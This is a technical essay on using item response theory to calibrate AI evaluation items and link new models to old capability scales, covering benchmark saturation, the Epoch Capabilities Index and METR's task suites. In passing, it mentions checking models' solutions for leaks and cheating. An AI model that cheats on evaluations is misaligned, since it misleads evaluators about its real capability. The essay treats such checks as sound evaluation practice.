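Test developers can choose which examinees get each new item. *An Adaptive Design for Item Parameter Online Estimation and Q-Matrix Online Calibration* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2021) found that matching new items to examinees gave more precise results than random assignment when examinees were scarce. According to *Optimal Item Calibration in the Context of the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test*, the new items usually come near the end of the test, when the software has a better estimate of each person's ability. An evaluator of AI models can give every new item to every model, but will still lack a model strong enough to solve the hardest ones.

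### What twenty failures show

If every model fails an item, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its difficulty is infinite, just as the ability estimate is for a model with a perfect record. A common starting value for the EM methods, which Xiong, Ding and colleagues describe in *Online Calibration of Polytomous Items Under the Graded Response Model* (2020), lies between the abilities of the people who solved the item and those who didn't, so it can't be computed when nobody solved the item.

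An evaluator can still calculate a floor, in the same way as the lower bound on a model's ability. For n models of equal ability, it is the difficulty at which they would all fail 5% of the time:

(1 − P)ⁿ = 0.05

Suppose twenty models with ability 2 each try an item once and fail, and the item has a discrimination of 1. Then, with 95% confidence, the chance of failure on each attempt is at least 0.861 and the difficulty is at least 3.82. Another twenty failures by models with ability 2 would raise the lower bound on difficulty to 4.55. If the additional failures came from models with ability 0 instead, the bound would rise only to 3.97, because those models would probably have failed anyway.

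The calculation assumes a discrimination that can't be confirmed from the answers, because every model would be expected to fail both a steep item just above its ability and a flat item far above it. With a discrimination of 2, the floor on the item's difficulty drops to 2.91, and with 0.5 it rises to 5.65. If the item could be arbitrarily steep, we can conclude from the failures only that its difficulty is above 2. A careful evaluator therefore uses the steepest discrimination that is plausible for the bank.

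Running one model many times raises the floor on an item's difficulty less than independent runs would, because repeated runs aren't independent, as METR's data showed. They may all fail because the model lacks one fact or technique that the item requires. When a model with ability 2 fails 100 runs, the formula gives a floor of 5.49 if the runs are independent, but −0.94 if they are completely dependent and so count as one failure.

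Takayama and Shimizu make the same point about calibration in general. Repeated queries reduce the noise in one model's result, but they don't add independent respondents. The 100 failures are good evidence that this model rarely solves the item, but much weaker evidence about other models with the same ability. Twenty models may also provide fewer than twenty independent results if half of them are versions of one model.

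### Hard or broken?

An item with a wrong answer key can produce the same record as a very hard one. Broken items also make up a larger share of the unsolved items than of the whole bank. Suppose a bank of 100 items includes five that are broken and ten that are sound but too hard for current models. If the models solve the other 85, one in three unsolved items is broken, compared with one in twenty across the bank.

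The evaluator can start by asking an expert who hasn't seen the answer key to solve the item from the instructions alone. If the expert's answer matches the key, the item is solvable and the key is probably right. If the expert fails, the item could still be sound, so it may be worth allowing more time or asking a second expert.

A program, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, can check some answers instead. The item's author should supply a reference solution that passes. This isn't enough on its own, because the author may know about requirements that the instructions leave out, like the second space in the SWE-Bench Pro task. The second solver should therefore work only from the material the model receives.

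Failed attempts often help show whether an item is hard or its answer key is wrong. If models from several developers reach the same answer by different routes and the key marks it wrong, the key may be at fault. But the models may also have been misled in the same way. For example, several could name the same building in response to the 1955 letter with the ZIP code and still be wrong. If the attempts fail at different steps, the item is more likely to be hard.

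Multiple-choice items allow an additional check. If twenty models guessed at random among four options, all of them would fail only 0.3% of the time, so high difficulty alone is a poor explanation for twenty failures. Either a wrong option attracts the models or the answer key is wrong.

The evaluator should also check whether the limit on output length cut off the models' responses. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* reports that, in one category, 95.7% of the responses from Phi-4-reasoning-plus originally hit the limit, and 8.1% still did after the limit was raised. The responses that hit the limit passed about 30 percentage points less often than the others.

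### Substitutes for a missing solver

An evaluator who has ruled out obvious faults in an item still needs a better estimate of its difficulty than a lower bound. Each substitute for calibrating with a stronger model changes what "difficulty" means.

A model that almost always fails an item may still solve it occasionally over many runs. A model with ability 2 has a 4.7% chance per run of solving an item of difficulty 5, and an 86% chance of solving it at least once in 40 independent runs. At difficulty 7, the chance of at least one success in 40 runs falls to 24%. If the same model succeeds once in 100 runs, the estimated difficulty is 6.60, with a 95% interval from about 4.9 to 10.3. Dependence between runs makes the real uncertainty larger.

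Repeated runs used this way keep the ordinary meaning of difficulty as long as the evaluator records the success rate. Counting the item as solved if at least one of 100 runs succeeds creates a different and much easier task. The model in this example has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 runs, which would lower the item's difficulty from 6.60 to 1.45.

On multiple-choice items, the probability that a failing model assigns to the correct option can count as partial success. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding models scored this way improved item calibration more efficiently than adding models scored right or wrong. But their formula has no guessing floor, so if a model of ability 2 gave each of four options a probability of 0.25, the item's estimated difficulty would be 3.10, however hard the item really is.

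A model may solve a new item for the first time when given a longer thinking budget or better tools. The evaluator should treat the improved setup as a separate, stronger model, as GIM does with its thinking budgets, and measure its ability on the calibrated items under the same conditions. Suppose the extra resources raise a model's ability from 2 to 4, and it then solves the new item half the time. The item's difficulty is 4, but an evaluator who used the model's old ability would record 2.

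Tools can also change which items are hard. A calculator, for example, makes some problems much easier and doesn't help with others. If a tool changes the order of the items by difficulty, the difficulties measured with it belong on a separate scale.

**Partial credit.** Xiong and colleagues extend the EM methods to items with several score levels. In their model, each level t has its own difficulty:

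P(score of at least t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₜ)))

Suppose ten of the twenty AI models complete the first stage of an item and none finishes it. The first stage then has a difficulty of about 2, but we still have only a lower bound on the difficulty of the full solution. The early stages do help us estimate the item's discrimination, because the statistical model assumes the same discrimination for every stage. Nobody can check that assumption for the last stage until an AI model completes it.

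Xiong and colleagues found acceptable accuracy in simulations with 300 to 700 examinees per item. Abilities and difficulties both ranged from −3 to 3, so the simulations don't show what happens when nobody reaches the top level.

Splitting a task into separate subtasks can underestimate its difficulty, because the evaluator has already divided it into steps, which may be the hardest part. For example, if a model with ability 2 solves each of four subtasks half the time, and the results are independent, it would complete all four 6.25% of the time. This puts the difficulty of the whole task at 4.71, which is best read as a rough minimum.

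Even when every model fails an item, a human expert can prove it is solvable by solving it. But the solution doesn't place the item on the models' difficulty scale. Doing that would require experts to answer the calibrated items too, and the order of difficulty would have to be roughly the same for people and models. METR's results on visual tasks show that the order can differ. Experts are also scarce for the hardest work.

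**A prior for difficulty.** The last option is to predict an item's difficulty, for example from human working time or the item's text, and combine the prediction with the failures. Suppose the prediction is 4, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Twenty failures by models of ability 2 raise the most probable difficulty to 5.42. With a prediction of 6, the same failures raise it to 6.50. The failures make low difficulties unlikely, but just over half of the difference between the two predictions remains. The estimate therefore depends partly on a forecast of what future models will find hard.

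Sharpnack and colleagues distinguish between a cold start, in which the software has only the features of a new item, and a jump start, in which it also has a few answers to it. They used limited data to launch two new kinds of question on Duolingo's practice test. A practice test suits this because a poor difficulty estimate does little harm there.

Provisional difficulties are also useful for deciding which models should try an item first. Bjermo and colleagues explain that test developers choose suitable examinees using guesses from experts or a small preliminary study. This usually works better than assigning examinees at random, unless the guesses are badly wrong. A bad guess used to choose models wastes some answers, but it doesn't shift a model's ability estimate as it would if used in scoring.

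### Calibration with nine models

Developers of tests for people can often collect hundreds of answers to a new item. Bjermo and colleagues cite a study in which 600 examinees were enough to estimate difficulty with a typical error below 0.15 and discrimination with a typical error below 0.2. But an evaluator may have fewer than a dozen suitable AI models.

Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, the method in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, uses nine reference models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each model attempts every item 40 times. The method has a separate scale for each of four categories, including following precise instructions and resisting pressure to accept a false claim.

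An item enters the bank only if at least one reference model passes it in 20% to 80% of its runs. When the researchers kept items that every model always passed or always failed, the standard errors were about a million logits. With the filter, they were about 0.4 logits.

One proposal for saving computation is to start with 14 runs per model and drop an item if each model passes either all of them or none. A model with a true pass rate of 20% would fail all 14 only 4.4% of the time. This would save an estimated 15% of the runs on average. An evaluator preparing for stronger models should set aside the items that every model failed on every run instead of deleting them, since they may be needed to test the next model.

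Nine models provide too little data to estimate discrimination reliably. The researchers hid 10% of the results and predicted them with several versions of item response theory. The one-parameter version, which gives every item the same discrimination, predicted best in three of the four categories. The two-parameter version fitted the visible results better than the one-parameter version but predicted the hidden ones worse in all four categories. Many of its discrimination estimates also hit the limits the researchers had set, a sign that it was fitting quirks of the nine models.

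Keeping one parameter per item is therefore reasonable, but the items' curves may still differ in steepness. If an item's curve is flatter than the common curve, its estimated difficulty will be wrong when the models that tried it have abilities far below the item's difficulty.

The researchers also removed one reference model at a time and recalibrated the items. The median change in difficulty was only about 0.1 logits, and the estimated ability of the removed model changed by at most 0.08. Yet in every category, at least one item moved by more than 10 logits, and the largest change was 13.9. A likely reason is that the removed model was the only one with a pass rate between 0% and 100% on that item. Such an item has little effect on a score based on hundreds of items, but it could greatly affect a strong model's score if the bank has only a few items near that model's ability.

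When a new model falls outside the range of the reference models, the software searches for about 50 new items that the new model passes roughly half the time. The reference models then attempt those items, and their answers alone determine the difficulties. In the instruction category, this raised the estimate for Falcon-H1R-7B from 1.38 to 1.76 when the researchers combined the new items with the whole bank, and to 1.99 when they used only the new items and those from the adaptive test. The reported standard errors were 0.03 and 0.04. These errors are too small to explain the gap between the two estimates because they leave out uncertainty in the item difficulties.

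The strongest reference model in this category had an ability of 0.96, not far below Falcon's. The reference models could still pass some runs on most of the new items, and the researchers had to drop only three. But on an item of difficulty 5, a model at 0.96 would pass fewer than one run in 40 on average. If a new model were strong enough to need items that hard, the reference models' results would again give little more than a lower bound on the items' difficulty.

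### When a model first solves the item

Calibrating an item on the first model that solves it and then using the item to measure that model is circular. Suppose the new model passes half of its 40 runs on each of ten new items, and every other model fails them all. If the evaluator assumes that the model's ability is 4, the items get a difficulty of 4. Scoring the model on them then gives an ability of 4, with a standard error of 0.1 if the runs are independent. If the evaluator had assumed 7, the result would have been 7, with the same standard error.

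A shrunken ability estimate causes a similar error. If a model's true ability is 6 but its estimate under a standard normal prior is 2.90, Method A will assign a difficulty of 2.90 to any item that the model solves half the time. The EM methods don't avoid this error, because their ability distributions normally depend on a prior too. If the model has solved every item in the old bank, its responses to those items give only a lower bound on its ability, and therefore on the new item's difficulty.

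A safer procedure keeps new items provisional until several models have provided useful answers:

1. Give the unsolved items to every new model, but leave them out of its score. Use any predicted difficulty only to decide which items to try first.

2. When a model solves an item, check the solution for leaks and cheating. Then repeat the run, ideally 20 times or more, to find out whether the model solves the item regularly or got lucky.

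3. Estimate the model's ability from the items that were already calibrated. Check how much the estimate depends on the prior, and if it has no upper bound, carry that uncertainty over to the new item.

4. Run the strongest older models on the item again. An occasional success by a model of known ability does more to fix the difficulty than another success by the new one.

5. Update the difficulty each time another model attempts the item. Hold the discrimination at a typical value for the bank until there are several models on both sides of the item.

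6. Admit the item to the bank only when it meets criteria set in advance. Reasonable ones are an independently confirmed answer, pass rates between 20% and 80% for at least two models from different developers, and a standard error below 0.5. Removing any one model should also move the difficulty by less than half a logit. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgment, but requiring two models guards against the huge shifts in the nine-model study.

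7. To score the first solver on the item, use a difficulty estimated without its answers. If the other models can't provide one, report its success rate on the item separately.

Even careful calibration leaves small errors, which can build up as each generation of items helps calibrate the next. Stocking simulated six rounds of online calibration and found that the scale drifted, according to Guo and Wang's *CAT Scale Stability* (2005).

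## Linking new items and new models to the old scale

Link errors can build up only if the new items and models are linked to the old scale. There is no link when every old model fails every new item and the new model solves every old item. In that case, adding harder items does not show how far the new model is above the old ones.

### A new model and new items that drift together

Suppose an old bank has 30 items of difficulty 2, and the strongest old model has ability 2. An evaluator adds 24 harder items, and every old model fails all of them. A new model then solves all 30 old items and 12 of the 24 new ones. Assume for now that the new items share one difficulty, and that every item has a discrimination of 1 and a guessing parameter of 0.

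The new model solves half of the new items, so its ability must be close to their difficulty. But those answers don't show where the model and the new items belong on the old scale. The table lists the probability of each part of the record as both are moved up the scale by the same amount. Of the old models, it includes only the strongest.

| Ability of the new model and difficulty of the new items | New model solves all 30 old items | Old model fails all 24 new items | New model solves exactly 12 new items |
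|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 5% | 16% |
| 6 | 58% | 65% | 16% |
| 8 | 93% | 94% | 16% |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 16% |

The last column stays the same because it depends only on the distance between the new model and the new items. The other two keep rising, so every step upward makes the whole record more probable. The low figures at 4 set a lower bound, as a perfect record or an unsolved item does, but the data don't rule out 10 or 20. They therefore can't show how much stronger the new model is. One ability estimate was already infinite before the evaluator added the harder items, and now 24 difficulty estimates are infinite as well.

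Software that uses a prior will still report an ability estimate. With a normal prior on the new model's ability, centered on 0, and no prior on the difficulties, the estimate is 4.3 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, 5.6 if it is 2, and 7.2 if it is 5. Such an estimate depends on the prior just as much as one from a perfect record, although the 12 failed items make it look more trustworthy.

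The new items are still useful for comparing new models with each other. If several new models take these items and get mixed results, the evaluator can measure the differences between those models in logits, on a separate scale.

No model has solved the 12 items that the new model failed. Unless the items are assumed to share a difficulty, the estimated difficulties of these 12 are therefore infinite, even relative to the new model. Placing them on the scale requires repeated runs, or other new models that solve some of them.

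### The condition for a finite answer

Chess ratings have the same problem. If the players of one club win every game against the players of another, a larger rating gap always fits the results better, so no finite gap fits best. The condition for finite ratings is that, however we divide the players into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. Ernst Zermelo worked this out in 1929, and Lester Ford published it again in 1957.

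*On the existence and uniqueness of maximum-likelihood estimates in the Rasch model* (Fischer, 1981) gives a condition for the estimates to be finite, which applies even when different AI models take different items. Suppose we draw an arrow from each model to every item it solves, and from each item to every model that fails it. The estimates are finite if and only if we can get from any model or item to any other by following the arrows. When the software also estimates discriminations, this condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient.

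In the example, every arrow between the two groups runs from the new model or a new item to an old model or item, so no path leads back. One success by an old model on a new item would create such a path, as would one failure by the new model on an old item.

If the new model fails one of the 30 old items, its estimated ability is finite but imprecise, at 5.9 with a standard error of about 1. A second failure lowers the estimate to 5.2. If the only failure comes from a wrong answer key, the link to the old scale is false, and an infinite estimate would be more useful to the evaluator as a warning.

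Without the link, maximum likelihood software may never converge. *Rasch Estimation*, a note on fitting procedures, describes runs in which the changes between iterations don't shrink and may even grow. In our example, the Newton–Raphson method would eventually raise the estimates for the new model and the new items by about one logit per iteration, so the reported ability would depend on when the software stopped.

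To test the link, an evaluator can add one logit to the new model's fitted ability and to the fitted difficulty of every new item, then recompute the likelihood of the data without any prior. If the likelihood rises, the data don't determine where the new model and items belong on the old scale.

### Supplying the missing link

The most direct solution is to add anchor items of intermediate difficulty, which the old models sometimes solve and the new model sometimes fails. If the anchor items all have the same difficulty, the best difficulty is halfway between the abilities of the old and new models. The table shows how many answers one old model and one new model must each give to measure the gap between their abilities with a standard error of 0.3.

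| Gap between the models, in logits | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|
| 2 | 113 |
| 4 | 212 |
| 6 | 492 |
| 8 | 1,258 |

Intermediate items are easiest to calibrate while some current models solve them and others fail. The evaluator also needs the old models' answers to any anchor items written later, and these may be impossible to collect if the developer has withdrawn those models.

This design assumes that an anchor item is equally difficult for old and new models of the same ability. To check this, the evaluator calibrates the anchor items once on the old models and once on the new ones, shifts one set of difficulties so that the averages match, and looks for items whose two difficulties still differ. The check can't detect a change that affects every anchor item equally, such as a leak of the whole set, because that change would look like a rise in ability. The evaluator could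 tell the two apart by testing the new models on fresh, secret items of the same kind.

A bridge model of intermediate strength can link the new items to the old scale without any extra items. Suppose the new model's true ability and the new items' true difficulty are both 6 on the old scale. A bridge model with ability 4 should fail about four of the 30 old items and solve about three of the 24 new ones. With one such model, the evaluator can place the new model on the old scale with a standard error of about 0.94, and with four, the error falls to 0.59. The error stays above 0.41 however many bridge models the evaluator adds, because the new model has answered each new item only once.

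This method assumes that the items have the same order of difficulty for the bridge model as for the other models. A bridge model that specializes in coding might fail old general-knowledge questions but solve new programming tasks. The new tasks would then look too easy, and the estimate of the new model's ability would be too low. Real models do specialize. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models tended to do better than their overall capability predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. An evaluator should therefore compute the link separately through bridge models from different developers, and report the whole range if the results differ by more than their standard errors allow.

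If no suitable bridge model exists, the evaluator can create one by running the new model with a smaller reasoning budget. The evaluator treats this version as a separate model, so they don't need to know in advance how much weaker it is. It only has to fail some old items and solve some new ones.

Linking through a model run on a smaller budget works only if the smaller budget weakens the model equally on old and new items. It might barely affect short factual questions but make long proofs impossible. If it lowers the model's ability by one logit on the old items and three on the new ones, the link will place the new items, and the model at full effort, two logits too high. Repeating the link with several budgets helps to check for this error, because the results should agree.

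Bridge models from several developers are probably the better main link, with reduced effort as a cross-check. The two designs depend on different assumptions, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than either one alone.

### Keeping old difficulties fixed or refitting everything

Once a link exists, the evaluator can keep the old item parameters fixed and estimate the new ones on the same scale, or refit all models and items together, which can also change the old scores.

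With fixed parameters, published scores don't change, which is convenient when a safety policy refers to a particular score. But errors in the old difficulties also stay, and they pass into each new set of items. If every link has an independent standard error of 0.3 logits, the combined standard error is 0.6 after four links and 0.9 after nine. A bias in one direction grows faster, and at 0.2 logits per link it reaches 1.8 after nine links.

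Joint refitting uses new answers to correct old difficulty estimates. For example, if a strong new model sometimes fails an item, the item may be harder than weaker models' results suggested. But refitting also changes old models' scores, even when nobody has tested them again. The oldest and newest models may also have no informative items in common, so comparing them still depends on every link in between. Refitting uses the data more efficiently but doesn't remove the uncertainty from those links.

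Both methods give biased ability estimates when some items' difficulty has changed for newer models. Suppose three of ten equally informative anchor items have become one logit easier for new models, perhaps because they leaked. With fixed difficulties, the new models' abilities come out about 0.3 logits too high. A joint fit gives each changed item a single difficulty between its old and new values, so it overestimates new models and underestimates old ones.

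Instead of removing a changed item, the evaluator can treat it as two items, one for the old models and one for the new. The item then no longer links the groups, but the answers still count within each group. If the evaluator removes every item that disagrees with the expected result, the link will produce that result even if it is wrong. The evaluator should therefore set the rule for removal before anyone sees its effect on the new model's score.

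A reasonable compromise for a running adaptive test is to keep the parameters fixed between scheduled refits, give each refit a version number, and publish the old models' revised scores with the new ones. Readers can then see whether a model's score rose because it improved or because the scale changed.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a large real-world example of joint refitting. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

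The index applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which serves as its discrimination, and the formula gives a model's expected average score. An average of 30% includes both successes and failures, so it can link a model and a benchmark in both directions, while a single answer to one item cannot.

Using averages lets Epoch AI include benchmarks without published item-level results, but it makes the weighting somewhat arbitrary. According to the original study, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers stayed the same.

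The original version set the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Using other benchmarks instead changed the results very little. The researchers also repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out a random set of benchmarks each time. The median rate of progress across these runs was 0.54 units per year (95% interval 0.43 to 0.64), close to the 0.55 in the main analysis.

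The amount of overlap mattered more for individual models. The study dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, and loosening this rule gave more models implausibly high or low capability estimates. Under the current rule in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after normalization, to enter the index. This rule is closer to the condition for a finite link.

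*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents the current version, which aims for better-justified uncertainty estimates. It gives capabilities and difficulties wide, flat priors, which avoid the strong pull of a standard normal prior. After fitting, the software rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

The two reference models have no uncertainty on the published scale because they define it. Errors in the estimated distance between them affect every other model's score instead. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 16 points above GPT-5. If the fitted distance between the reference models were 5% larger and nothing else changed, that lead would shrink by about 0.8 points.

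Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's score may shift slightly when new data arrive, even if its own results haven't changed. OpenAI's o3 has a score of 147.06 in one of Epoch AI's tables and 146.76 in another. The difference is small compared with the first table's 90% interval for o3, 145.34 to 148.51.

Epoch AI called the index "saturation-proof" at launch because models remain comparable as individual benchmarks saturate. This is true as long as harder benchmarks still produce mid-range scores for the newest models and have good links to the older ones. Combining benchmarks doesn't provide information about the strongest models if all the benchmarks are too easy for them.

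New benchmarks have the opposite problem at first, because most models score near zero on them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says its difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high for this reason, and much more uncertain than the others. If later models do well on such a benchmark, its inflated difficulty could raise their ability estimates until a refit corrects it.

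Like any logit scale, the index also stretches small differences near the ceiling. For ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, Epoch AI gives a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. On this benchmark alone, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to about 0.2 index points, but a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 3.3. Epoch AI puts recent frontier progress at 14 points per year, so one percentage point near the top could look like almost three months of progress. The full index combines many benchmarks, which reduces the effect unless most of them are near the ceiling too.

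Even very hard benchmarks have reached that point. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench.

A score of exactly 100% would break the index's statistical model, so the software replaces it with 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticizes the index's dependence on this choice. The replacement subtracts a tenth of a point from a perfect score on a 100-question benchmark and a whole point on a 1,000-question benchmark. Based on the ARC-AGI curve alone, replacing 100% with 99% would give an index of about 167, while 99.9% would give 178 and 99.99% would give 189, even though the AI model's answers are the same in all three cases. The actual effect is smaller because the index allows for noise and uses other benchmarks.

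The choice of benchmarks also affects how models rank. Jaeho Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra's index is 170 on mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. The general index puts Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1, but a new set of programming benchmarks could reverse that order even if neither model changed.

Anthropic's internal version of the index has the kind of weak link described above. The internal version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own, according to *Epoch AI*, a summary page on the research group's work. Few results connect the internal and public benchmarks, so the internal scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, even though both versions use the same method and call the result an ECI score.

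## How fast item banks lose their hardest items and when to replace them

Within months of its release, an item bank can run out of items that are still hard for the strongest models. An evaluator who tracks how many of these items remain can have harder ones ready before those run out.

### Measuring the loss

The evaluator needs to know how many items the strongest model fails, how much headroom is left, and what standard error the test can still reach for that model. Suppose a bank has 100 items at each whole-number difficulty from −3 to 3, all with discrimination 1 and no guessing, and the adaptive test gives 50 of them.

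| Ability of the strongest model | Share of the bank it fails | Headroom | Standard error from the best 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 1 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 14% | 0 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 7% | −1 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 3% | −2 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 1% | −3 | 0.67 |

Headroom, the gap between the difficulty of the hardest items and the ability of the model being tested, gives the earliest warning that a bank is running out of hard items. At ability 3 there is no headroom left, but the standard error is as low as it was at ability 2. Measuring headroom from, say, the twentieth-hardest sound item is safer than measuring it from the hardest.

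Average accuracy can completely hide the loss of a bank's hardest items. Suppose the strongest model easily solves 900 of the 1,000 items in one bank and has an even chance on each of the other 100. Its accuracy is about 95%, and those 100 items alone measure its ability with a standard error of 0.2. In a second bank of 1,000 items, the model easily solves 700 and fails the other 300 because their answer keys are wrong. Its accuracy of only 70% suggests plenty of room for improvement, but the bank has no items left that can measure its ability.

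### Signs of saturation in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to its ceiling. They compare the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the standard error of that gap:

S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, the study's range for high or very high saturation. The proportion was 42.9% for benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% for those more than five years old. That difference could be due to chance, but many benchmarks saturate within two years of release.

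Larger benchmarks held up better, as did expert-written ones compared with others of similar age. Keeping test questions private made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

The estimate of "nearly half" is probably high. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the noise as if each benchmark had only the square root of its real number of questions, so a benchmark of 10,000 questions counts as having 100. If its top models score around 90%, a gap of 2.5 percentage points counts as high saturation, even though that gap is about six standard errors when calculated from all 10,000 questions. When the real number of questions was used, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category out of five, though the order of the benchmarks changed little.

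The index also measures how close together the top scores are, whether those scores are high or low. Harder items would not help if the top models are all stuck at a low score, but Akhtar and colleagues point out that the benchmark may become useful again when models improve.

The index can mislead an evaluator who is worried about a single very strong model. Suppose the best model scores 99% on 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 80%. The index is about 0.001, in the lowest saturation category, even though the benchmark has almost no room left to measure improvement in the best model.

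### How quickly the ARC-AGI puzzles fell

The ARC-AGI benchmarks of abstract puzzles show how short a test's useful period can be. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. If the log-odds of the best score rose steadily over those 18 months, it was between 10% and 90% for only about 12 of them. The rest of the time, nearly every puzzle was either too hard or too easy to separate leading models.

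ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive environments, lost its hard items faster. Patel and colleagues note that in March 2026, people could solve all of it and frontier models scored below 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to the same ARC Prize results.

The same environments therefore left room to measure improvement under one setup but not the other. An evaluator who calculated a growth rate from the rise from below 1% to 100% would be combining gains from the better model with gains from the better setup. Growth rates used for planning should come from one fixed setup, or from setups that the evaluator treats as separate models.

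### METR's replacement cycle

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its software suite, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It acknowledged at the time that the new suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the expanded suite as nearly saturated. The expansion extended the suite's useful life by a little over three months, until the 16-hour warning in May.

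All 73 added tasks came from HCAST, an existing METR collection, and had passed its quality checks too late for the first version. METR was therefore drawing partly on a reserve, which is quicker than writing new tasks, but it can use each reserve only once.

The expansion also changed the growth rate that an evaluator would use for planning. The estimated doubling time of the time horizon fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

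METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the old models. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by running reserve items on current models while those models are still available.

### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update with the longer tasks on November 20, more than six months after the warning. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks frontier models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold per year.

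Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Using estimates made the long tasks quicker to add, but it makes their position at the top of the scale less certain.

No model has yet designed an AI evaluation that METR could use. On that task, every model was "clearly below the bar" a year ago, but Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar". The update includes too few such judgment tasks to predict how quickly models will improve on them.

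The update also includes a new capability index, MCI. A capability index can combine tasks for which the time a human takes means little, but it still needs tasks that the strongest models fail.

### Calculating the remaining life

The remaining life of a bank is its headroom divided by the frontier's growth rate, with both on the same scale. For tasks measured in human time, the convenient unit is a doubling:

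remaining life = log₂(longest task ÷ frontier time horizon) × doubling time

Suppose a suite has plenty of tasks up to 128 hours long and the strongest model has a time horizon of 16 hours. The horizon must double three times to reach 128 hours, which would take about 11 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

Precise measurement ends earlier, because the evaluator needs tasks both at and above the model's ability. METR's old suite had tasks up to 30 hours, and METR stopped trusting it at 16 hours, a little over half. At the same ratio, a suite with tasks up to 128 hours would be reliable only up to about 68 hours. The table shows how the dates change with the doubling time.

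| Doubling time | Months until the frontier reaches 68 hours | Months until it reaches 128 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR's trend since 2019) | 13.5 | 19.3 |
| 131 days (since 2023, January estimate) | 9.0 | 12.9 |
| 3.6 months (November update) | 7.5 | 10.8 |
| 89 days (since 2024, January estimate) | 6.1 | 8.8 |

If the frontier is already at a 40-hour work week, as the November results suggest, this suite would last six months and give precise results for less than three.

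The same calculation works for an adaptive bank on a logit scale. In BRIDGE's regression, each doubling of human time adds about 0.69 units of difficulty, so a doubling every 3.6 months is growth of about 0.19 units per month. At that rate, the strongest model would move down one row of this section's first table roughly every five months. An evaluator with results from several generations of models should instead use the growth rate measured on the bank's own scale.

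This calculation is fairly robust to errors in human times. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If every task's time is off by the same factor, the error cancels because the frontier and the longest tasks shift by that factor too.

It does not cancel out when the longest tasks are the most overrated. In the earlier example, a task estimated at 24 hours would probably take about 8.4 hours. That difference is one and a half doublings, so the estimate overstates the bank's headroom by more than five months.

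Doublings of task length aren't equally hard for models either. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises as human completion time goes from 2 to 30 minutes, but rises almost steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If difficulty also levels off among tasks that take people several weeks, the best models could get through that range much faster than the formula predicts.

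### Whether item writers can keep up

People can write short questions fast enough to replace the ones an item bank loses. Each of the 820 problems in GIM took about 11 person-hours to write, review and check. At that rate, ten people working full time could produce 100 new problems in under three weeks.

Long tasks are much slower. Timing three people on one 128-hour task takes 384 hours of skilled work, and each person needs more than three weeks even if nothing goes wrong. METR then typically takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a single model, because the software breaks, some tasks need repair and reviewers have to check for cheating.

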